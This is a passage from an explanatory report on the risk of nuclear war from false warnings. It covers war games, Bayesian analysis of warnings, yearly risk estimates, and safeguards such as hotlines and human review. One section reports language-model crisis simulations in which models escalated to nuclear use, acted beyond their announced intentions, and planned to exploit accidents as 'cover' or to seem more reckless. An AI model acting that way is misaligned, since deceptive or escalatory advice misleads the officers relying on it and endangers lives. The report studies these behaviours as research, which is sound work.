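Players know that nobody will die, so they can be bold. They may use a new weapon because it makes play more interesting, which could be one reason so many teams used the cyber exploit or invented one. In that game the neighbour never struck back, and the organisers told teams that their choices in the first scenario would not affect the second.

But a player who decides to wait in a game will not lose a city or an election. Players may also want to look responsible in front of colleagues, or guess that the researchers are interested in nuclear use and behave accordingly. They are rested and have hours to talk, whereas a real leader might be exhausted and frightened. It is hard to know in advance whether that leader's fear of nuclear war would outweigh the fear of being hit first.

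Some games absorb their players. Schneider and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's recollection that participants began to treat a game as real, or as something that could happen. Schneider's team used long discussions and a detailed scenario to encourage this, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how well it works. The CSIS players did feel some of the political pressure a real cabinet would face. One insisted that retaliation be visible, because the public would never hear about a covert response.

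These influences push in opposite directions, so nobody can simply adjust the results for them. Comparisons between groups in the same game are more reliable than the overall rates, because all the players knew it was a game. The difference between 21 per cent of teams with only an exploit and none of those with only a vulnerability is therefore better evidence than the overall 9 per cent rate of nuclear use. Even this comparison could mislead if playing a game makes people particularly keen to try a cyber weapon.

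## Crisis simulations with language models

Human war games are slow and expensive to run. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can play a leader in the same crisis hundreds of times. Armed forces are also trying out these models for their own work. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon tested five models on military planning in 2023. Three years later, a chatbot used for real intelligence work produced the false report about the Chinese ship.

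No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use force. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision if it described a rival's malfunction to an analyst as a deliberate attack.

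### Early simulations

Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day it chose actions for every country from a list of 27, which ranged from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike. They tested five models, with ten runs for each of three opening situations. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes abruptly, and tended to build up the countries' armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 used them in at most about 0.2 per cent of its actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

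One opening situation was a cyberattack by one country on another. It had no consistent effect on how far the models escalated compared with a neutral opening. However, the researchers told the models that an attack had taken place, so the models did not have to interpret an ambiguous event.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included an accident in its simulated crisis. In 48 teams, 214 national-security experts played advisers to the American president during a stand-off with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired, causing Chinese casualties. The researchers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended and asked for a plan.

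Every team therefore represented the United States, which had caused the accident, and knew that it was an accident. Nobody played the Chinese government, which would have had to decide whether to believe the American explanation.

For between 9 and 16 of the 21 possible actions, the models chose the action about as often as the experts did, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5, came closest. After the misfire, all three were more likely than the experts to increase defence production, but Lamparth and colleagues found no clear pattern of greater escalation at that stage. The debates that the models wrote for their imaginary advisers were less convincing, because the advisers rarely disagreed and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. Simulations with so little disagreement are a poor test of whether colleagues would restrain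 a hasty leader, as one team did in Schneider and colleagues' game.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted more recent models against each other in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from that intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Twelve games had deadlines between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns.

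The table shows how often each model's moves reached each of three levels of severity. Each model has 14 appearances because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Threat to destroy cities or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

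Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This figure may be too high, because it covers every move at or above that level, and two of the higher options are only threats against cities. It also appears to include moves that became nuclear strikes only by accident, because the count of all-out attacks includes them. Even so, the models were much more likely to use nuclear weapons than the teams in Schneider and colleagues' game. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

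GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. A similar effect in a real adviser would be worrying because a missile warning leaves very little time to respond. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

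One of those scenarios was a rough test of false intelligence. Its briefing said that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that the side that hesitated would be annihilated. Both players apparently received this warning, although neither had made a move. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that its intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps" and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

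The warning was stated with high confidence, but Claude's doubt came from a general rating of intelligence about the opponent elsewhere in its instructions. A single phrase about the quality of the evidence may therefore have affected its opening move, though one game is not enough to establish that.

### How the models interpreted accidents

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a player chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of an accident that made the action one to three steps more severe. The chance was higher if the player had judged the risk of miscalculation to be high. The player learned that the increase was unintended, but the opponent saw only the more severe action. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

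In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated its choice by three steps, to an attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war here, but his main text makes clear that it did not.

Opposing models mistook accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. Jervis expected human leaders to make a similar mistake.

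But suspicion was often reasonable in this game. Claude's actions at the higher levels went beyond its announced intention 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Accidents affected at most about 15 per cent of nuclear-level choices, so most of these mismatches were probably deliberate. Assuming intent would be less reliable against a government that generally did what it announced.

Payne supports his conclusion with quotations but does not report how often opponents considered an accident. He also does not compare their responses to accidents with their responses to deliberate moves of the same severity. The study therefore shows that models can mistake an accident for aggression, but not how often they do. Payne recorded the accidents turn by turn and published his results, so another researcher could check this.

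No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so. Some instead planned to take advantage of the confusion. Claude wrote that one accident might "provide cover" for its next, deliberate step, and Gemini expressed hope that another accident had made it look more reckless than it was.

Governments do sometimes admit such accidents, as India did in 2022. The rules of the game may explain part of the difference. Territory went to whichever side took the more severe action, and a side with enough territory won. A player that reassured its opponent gained nothing directly and might lose the benefit of seeming dangerous. This may also partly explain why no player made concessions.

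### A study that found more restraint

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, many versions of 76 escalation scenarios and asked for a single recommendation each time instead of running a continuing game. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using force, either conventional or nuclear. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

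The contrast with Payne's results comes partly from what each study counted. Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, each containing many decisions, so an action that is rare in a single answer can still occur in many games. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a game with two players and 12 turns, or 24 decisions in total, would have a 38 per cent chance of at least one nuclear strike (1 − 0.98²⁴). The rest of the contrast probably comes from the game itself, in which players provoked each other and could see that they were losing.

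Jensen and colleagues also tested how much the wording mattered by adding sentences to some versions that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, another Chinese model. It made no significant difference for the other five models.

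Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because the advice may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in a language can strengthen a model's restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

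The answers also varied when the researchers changed only the order of the options. They put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was typical. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee caution.

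For an unexplained failure, the most serious limitation is the list of options, which left out asking for more information and contacting the rival privately. These are among the first things a government with blank warning screens should do. When the researchers let the models reject the list in a small follow-up test, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly combining the existing options or attaching conditions to them.

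### Whether the results apply to real advice

The models may be imitating what people have written about war. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars have written more about how conflicts escalate than how they de-escalate, and that models may have picked up this emphasis in training. Payne similarly points to Cold War texts that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. A model could also be giving a nuclear crisis the dramatic ending it would have in a thriller.

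Payne's briefings may have encouraged the models to imitate historical figures. They described one leader as a young, Harvard-educated president worried about looking weak and the other as an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. A model could easily link these descriptions to Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently after reading the same briefings, so the historical parallel cannot have dictated their choices. That is a fair point, but the models could have imitated different parts of the same literature.

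Imitation of fiction weakens these simulations as evidence of how human leaders would behave, but it matters less for the risk from an AI adviser. An officer's request during a real crisis would also resemble the opening of a thriller. If the model responded by suggesting that a failure was an attack, it could mislead the officer whether the suggestion came from analysis or from fiction. None of these studies measured whether officers would believe what the models wrote.

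Some of these studies also have few runs. Rivera and colleagues ran each combination of model and opening ten times, and Payne's contrast between games with and without deadlines rests on 14 appearances by GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, which makes their averages much more reliable, but answering multiple-choice questions is still unlike handling a crisis.

Results can also go out of date quickly. In Rivera and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was among the models most prone to escalate, while its GPT-4 was among the least. By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues were testing newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used in his study published that February. They recommend testing each system as its users have set it up, because the instructions, documents and tools an organisation adds may change how the underlying model behaves.

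## Calculating the risk from a false warning

War games and simulations can help estimate how people or language models would respond to a warning, but not how likely the warning is to be true. Analysts can calculate that with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how new evidence should change a probability, if they have three numbers.

### From a warning to a probability

The base rate, *p*, is the chance that an attack begins in a given hour. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that the warning system reports a real attack. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that it reports an attack in an hour when there is none. All three must refer to the same length of time.

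A warning can come from a real attack that the system has detected, which has a probability of *pd*, or from a false alarm when there is no attack, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)*f*. The chance that the warning is true is *pd* as a share of the two together:

P(attack | warning) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks (*d* = 0.99) and has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm each hour (*f* = 0.0001), or about one every 14 months. Assume also that the chance of an attack in peacetime is one in 10 million each hour (*p* = 0.0000001). Over 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years, there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so a warning would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being true.

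In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in 10,000 an hour (*p* = 0.0001), or about 7 per cent over 30 days. With the same sensor, ten million hours of crisis would produce about 990 true warnings and 1,000 false ones, so a warning would be about 50 per cent likely to be true.

People often neglect base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates this with breast-cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women, but only about 7 per cent of the women who test positive have cancer, because only 1 per cent of those screened have it. A warning crew that made the same mistake would trust a peacetime alarm far too much.

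In a crisis, leaders may instead set the base rate of attack too high. Nobody can measure that rate, and Jervis's work suggests that leaders tend to overestimate a rival's hostility. If they put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 an hour rather than one in 10,000, they would judge the same warning 91 per cent likely to be true.

Officers can apply the same rule when the warning network goes down. Suppose half of all attackers would disable the network before striking, and that it fails by itself once in 1,000 hours. In the crisis above, an unexplained failure would then mean about a 5 per cent chance of attack, compared with 50 per cent for a positive warning. An outage is weaker evidence because networks often break down and an attacker may not disable them.

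NORAD's procedures seem to have allowed less for this. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair's 1993 account, according to which NORAD was worried enough about sabotage to treat the inexplicable loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. In the example, that would mean treating a 5 per cent chance as if it were 50 per cent.

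### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor detects real attacks as reliably as the first and confirms only 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms. The table continues the invented example and shows the chance that an attack is under way after the first sensor has reported one.

| Second sensor | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50% |
| Confirms the attack, and its faults are independent | 9% | 99% |
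| Confirms the attack, but one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both sensors | 0.9% | 90% |
| Confirms the attack, but every false alarm comes from such a fault | 0.1% | 50% |
| Is working and detects nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

A working sensor that detects nothing is very reassuring, even in a crisis. Such readings helped officers dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

A shared fault removes the benefit of the second sensor. Officers who did not know about the fault would be 99 per cent sure of an attack when they should be 50 per cent sure. Simulated attack data like the data that reached NORAD's screens in 1979 could cause this error if it appeared on both the satellite and radar displays.

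*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, calculated how much the risk of a mistaken launch depends on whether warning sensors fail independently. NORAD's records showed six serious false alarms, which Marsh treated as one a year. If the president launched on a single sensor's report, the expected wait for a mistaken launch could be as short as one year. If he required reports from two independent sensors, their false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, and the expected wait would be at least 19,467 years. But if one false alarm in 1,000 came from a fault shared by both sensors, that figure would fall to about 950 years. Marsh also noted that sabotage would shorten the wait.

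A warning system can also treat political tension as if it were a second sensor. According to Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. Tension justifies raising the base rate, but it does not confirm that missiles are in the air. In the example, a warning from one sensor during a crisis is 50 per cent likely to be true, but NORAD's formula would have given it the same high confidence as a warning from two sensors, which is 99 per cent likely to be true.

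### When a government should respond

The right response also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a false warning and *M* the cost of ignoring a real one. If the probability of an attack is *P*, responding has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*F*, and ignoring the warning has an expected cost of *PM*. Responding is therefore better when

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

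If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If responding to a false warning is nine times as harmful, it is 90 per cent. The 60 per cent threshold in the earlier example based on Schelling comes from the same formula, where *F* is 60 and *M*, the difference between being struck first and striking first, is 40.

*M* includes only the harm that a timely response would have prevented. A government whose submarines can retaliate next week loses little by waiting. *M* is higher if leaders fear that the attack will destroy their missiles or cut them off from their forces. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* describes the argument that nobody could be certain the command system would keep working after an attack, and that even if it did, retaliation would be much less effective.

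Suppose *F* is 90 and *M* is 10, which makes the threshold 90 per cent. If fear of losing the missiles raises *M* to 110, the threshold drops to 45 per cent. The single sensor's warning in a crisis, at 50 per cent, is now above the threshold for firing, although it is no more reliable than before. The political scientist Michael Wallace wanted better protection for command systems partly for this reason. He told Peace Magazine in 1986 that such protection would let an official argue for waiting to see whether the missiles on the screen were real.

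A milder response has a lower threshold. Sending crews to their bombers does little harm if the warning is false, so it can make sense even when an attack is very unlikely. With *F* at 1 and *M* at 50, the threshold is 2 per cent. But *F* should include the danger of alarming a rival as well as the fuel and lost sleep. A commander who leaves out that danger will set the threshold too low.

*F* and *M* are both very hard to measure. If the response is a nuclear launch, *F* includes the deaths it causes and the war that follows, and governments may disagree about how much foreign lives should count. *M* depends on whether retaliation would save anyone by destroying missiles the enemy has not yet fired. If it would only punish the enemy, *M* could be close to zero, and a government would have almost no reason to launch before it was certain of an attack, although admitting this would weaken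 its deterrent.

The probability is uncertain too. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, by Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, points out that the evidence behind such figures may be so thin that the figures are imprecise. A leader whose advisers put the chance of an attack between 10 and 90 per cent learns little by comparing it with a threshold of 50 per cent. A precise number can hide this problem. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) raises a related concern that official estimates of how reliably American nuclear command and weapons would work may give commanders false confidence.

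If there is time to collect more evidence, an analyst can repeat the calculation as each report arrives, using the previous result as the new base rate. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) proposes a model of this kind for deciding when to alert national leaders. It weighs the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one and accounts for the time the planned response would need.

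### Estimating the risk in a crisis

To estimate how often a false warning might start a war, researchers need to know how often serious alarms occur, how many remain unexplained when time runs out, and how often leaders would then launch. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about 50 per cent of lengthy crises.

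They used NORAD's data on false alarms and assumed that both superpowers would launch on warning. Wallace told Peace Magazine that leaders would have less than a minute to decide, because American Pershing II missiles and missiles from Soviet submarines close to the coast could reach their targets so quickly. He also said that the Cuban missile crisis had changed both sides' alert status for 30 days.

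The result is very sensitive to decision time. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted this part of the earlier work, assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution. The chance that an alarm outlasts a decision time of *w* minutes is then e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average resolution time, with a central value of 3.5 minutes. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, about 21 would occur in a 30-day crisis. A government with 10 minutes to decide would have about a 70 per cent chance of facing at least one alarm that it could not resolve in time, compared with about 7 per cent for a government with 20 minutes.

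However, an unresolved alarm does not necessarily lead to a launch. Marsh criticised an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and for treating retaliation as automatic once an alarm had lasted too long. She argued that the number of conferences had risen partly because of more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules on when to hold a conference. The 50 per cent figure also applies only if a crisis occurs, and Wallace and his co-authors did not estimate how often crises would occur.

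### Estimating the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues added the chance of a crisis. Their fault tree combines false alarms in quiet times, false alarms in crises and nuclear terrorism that resembles a missile attack. They treated most inputs as ranges and drew 10,000 sets of values from them. They put the chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia at 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 per cent, which amounts to counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only such crisis in 50 years. Each crisis was assumed to last 13 to 30 days. For alarm rates, they used American records from 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's warning system behaved like America's.

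Its results, in the preprint of the article, depend on whether leaders might believe a false alarm in quiet times.

| Assumption | Average yearly risk | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in quiet times or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of each range is hundreds or thousands of times the bottom, so the average alone is not very informative. Decision time again has a large influence. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median in the first row would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

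The estimate of whether leaders would launch has the least evidence behind it. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered a nuclear response to a false warning. In 1995, Russia's warning system misidentified a Norwegian scientific rocket as an American submarine missile, and President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase containing the launch codes but did not launch. The researchers started by treating every probability of a launch as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. Yeltsin's restraint lowered that average to one in three for quiet times. They had no cases from a crisis, so the average for a crisis stayed at one in two.

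These are standard ways to represent ignorance, and they are probably too high for a decision that could destroy the leader's own country. They also mean that halving the alarm rate does not halve the estimated risk. The model estimates how well officers filter out false alarms from the number of alarms that have gone no further, so fewer alarms provide less evidence that the filter works.

Other simplifications could make the estimate too low. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge leaving out many ways the system might fail. Their fault tree also ends with a launch by the government that received the false warning, so it does not cover a rival that sees the resulting alert and strikes first. That possibility matters just as much in the naval stand-off. The fault tree also leaves out India, Pakistan and China.

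Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, applied Bayes' rule to historical mishaps instead of using a fault tree. He weighted each mishap by how easily officers could have mistaken it for an attack, and the weights totalled 100 units of risk. He initially assumed a 10 per cent chance that each unit would produce a mistake, but he counted only one mistake in the record, the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, which lowered his estimate to 1.4 per cent. He combined this with his own estimates of whether a mistake would lead to war and put the risk of war from mishaps at 34.9 per cent over the Cold War, or about 1 per cent a year.

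Without the 1983 alarm, the total falls to 14.6 per cent, or less than 0.4 per cent a year. More than half of Lundgren's estimate comes from that alarm, which he counted as a mistake even though the officer on duty called the warning false. He also guessed that the false attack warning of November 1979 would have had about a 76 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war if nobody had corrected it.

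The computer scientist Martin Hellman had earlier put the risk of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes at about 1 per cent a year. The three estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman accepts that transferring these methods from engineering to nuclear deterrence raises serious difficulties.

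In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) describe 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and list 60 historical incidents, but they give no probability because they decided that an estimate would require too much guesswork. Some experts think many of the incidents came very close to war, while another has argued that none has since 1945. Baum and Barrett had helped to produce the 2013 estimate, so their caution deserves some weight.

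### What years without a nuclear war can prove

No nuclear war has occurred in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk were constant at *r* a year, the chance of no war in that time would be e^(−77*r*), by the general rule for zero counts that *Late-Night Thoughts About the Significance of a Small Count* applies to physics. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/77, or roughly 4 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any constant yearly risk from zero to about 4 per cent.

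Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war is too weak a test to choose between the models. The chance of such a period is 46 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. If the two risks seemed equally likely at first, this record favours the lower one by only about two to one. Yet the chance of a nuclear war in the next century is about 63 per cent at the higher risk and about 10 per cent at the lower.

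Barrett and colleagues applied a similar test to the 37 years from 1975, the year they assume the current warning systems and procedures came into use. This gave an upper limit of about 8 per cent, well above their own averages. They conceded that many readers might find even 8 per cent too high to be a useful check.

A long peace is also weak evidence that the world has become safer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated large wars starting at random at a constant rate. Most simulated histories included a period at least as long and as peaceful as the years from 1940 to 2003.

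The risk of a false warning starting a war probably rises sharply in a crisis, so it may make more sense to estimate the risk per crisis than per year. But there have been very few crises. Hellman counted between one and three events in 50 years that could have led to nuclear war. With three such crises and no war, the same kind of 95 per cent limit allows a risk of up to 63 per cent in each crisis. With only one, it allows up to 95 per cent.

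## Hotlines, human review and other safeguards

Estimates of the yearly risk differ widely, but in all the models it falls when leaders have more time, sensors fail independently, and one sensor's report is not enough to justify a launch. Some safeguards are meant to create these conditions. Others limit what armed forces do after an alarm, or help a government explain itself to its rival.

### Checking the signal

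Comparing satellite and radar data has the best record of any safeguard, since it showed within minutes that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. But it requires both kinds of sensor to be working. Russia had lost the last of its old warning satellites by early 2015 and did not launch the first of a new type until that November, so in between it had to rely on radar.

A government can also arrange its forces so that it does not need to find out whether a warning is real before missiles land. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, one of which is always at sea, and has said since the late 1990s that they are normally at several days' notice to fire. A false alarm therefore puts little pressure on Britain to launch. The United States told its planners in 2013 to reduce the role of launching under attack, but kept the option. China long stored most of its warheads apart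 from their missiles, but the Pentagon reports that it is now building the ability to launch on warning.

Opponents of taking missiles off alert argue that governments would put them back on alert in a crisis and might race to do it first. This objection is serious for any measure that crews can quickly reverse, but weaker against relying on submarines, which can stay hidden throughout a crisis.

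The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that, by most accounts, Perimeter would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Its defenders say it let leaders wait before launching, because retaliation would follow even if they were dead. However, a false reading of nuclear explosions during a communications failure might have met the same conditions. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

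Governments promise human review more often than any other safeguard. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification and covered only the final decision, not the software that might inform it. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a "human in the loop" in every critical step that informs a president's choice to start or end nuclear use, and in carrying out the order.

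Trump and Xi reportedly extended the idea to other weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him more narrowly as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how it will work.

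A human reviewer who sees only what a machine has already processed may add little protection. Saltini and Pan raised this objection about nuclear launch decisions, and the false report about the Chinese ship illustrates the same problem in ordinary operations. People took part at every stage, so boarding the ship would have satisfied either of Bessent's versions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

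A definition would help, but the reviewer also needs information that has not passed through the same software, and enough time to use it. An officer who can only approve or reject a program's summary lacks both. In November 1979, NORAD's staff had the time and means to contact the radar sites directly.

### Limiting the response

If a false signal gets through, a circuit breaker can still limit how automated systems respond. Cyber defence software might be allowed to block traffic inside its own network but need a person's approval to act outside it. An air-defence battery might stop after a set number of shots. Since 2012, American policy has included a similar limit, requiring an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. A 2023 revision added limits on the area in which it can act.

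Such limits are hard to evaluate because an attack that software blocked leaves little public trace. Unlike a trading halt, a military limit also binds only one side. An enemy that knew a battery would stop after four shots could send four decoys first. Limits therefore make most sense where a pause does little harm. A government loses little by waiting an hour before hacking back at a suspected intruder, but it cannot wait an hour to shoot down a missile.

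A mistaken launch has to be stopped before the missile leaves, because American nuclear missiles on alert, unlike those used in tests, carry no device for destroying them in flight. In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, so that one launched by accident would be more likely to fall in the ocean. But crews can restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side can verify the other's settings. The agreement also does not prevent a launch that leaders order because they believe a false warning.

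Separating nuclear and conventional systems makes a failure less alarming. If a satellite carries only conventional military messages, its loss is little evidence of an attack on the nuclear deterrent. The current US AEHF communications satellites carry both nuclear and conventional messages, but the Space Force is developing a separate system for each. Separation is expensive, and it shows an enemy which satellites matter most for nuclear war. Some officers may also value shared satellites because a rival might hesitate to attack one if the attack could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

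Separate networks cannot prevent attacks on warning systems during a conventional war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none, so Moscow had little reason to see the damage as preparation for a nuclear strike. The same damage from an American missile would have been much more dangerous.

### Telling the other side

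The last step in the chain is the rival's interpretation of what it sees. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the leaders took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side had an exact text to translate.

The United States used the hotline in June 1967 in a situation much like that of the dispersing bombers. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. The exchange shows that a government can explain an alarming movement while it is happening, but not that Moscow would otherwise have misread the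 flight. Both leaders also wanted to stay out of the war.

A September 1971 agreement between the two countries applies even more directly to a failed warning network. Each must immediately notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. They must also notify each other of any accidental or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation, and do everything possible to make the weapon harmless. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must try to act in a way the other will not misinterpret.

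This agreement's weakness is that each government decides for itself whether the risk is serious enough to report. Moscow apparently learned of the November 1979 false alarm from its own intelligence or from newspapers. Washington could have argued that the agreement did not apply, since its sensors had detected nothing and nobody had interfered with them. Neither side is publicly known to have reported interference under the agreement.

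Notices of missile tests have become routine because they reveal much less. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and landing area. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep giving these notices. But a notice helps only if it reaches the radar crew. Norway had told Russia weeks in advance about the scientific rocket that set off an alert in Russia's warning system in 1995, but the message never reached the crew.

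A joint warning centre might have solved this problem, and the United States and Russia briefly ran one. They feared that computers would fail when the date changed to 1 January 2000, so Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado for several weeks and watched the same warning data. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share data on launches. It never opened, first because the governments disagreed over taxes and legal liability, and then because their relations deteriorated. The temporary centre shows that rivals can share warning data when they fear the same software fault, but it operated in a calm period and nothing serious went wrong.

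In 2013, the United States and Russia added channels for communicating about cyber incidents, including a secure telephone line between senior officials and a way to send notices through the centres that handle missile notifications. In the best-known use of these channels, in October 2016, the United States warned Russia about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but because it was an accusation, it did not test whether the channels could help persuade a rival that an intrusion was an accident.

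Other calls have gone unanswered. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing of the Belgrade embassy in 1999. After the aircraft collision in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach them for hours. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said that calls on the hotline rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

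The equipment worked in these cases, and improving it would not address the possible reasons for China's silence. Chinese officials may have been unable to speak until their leaders had settled on a position, and Beijing has also used silence to show displeasure.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

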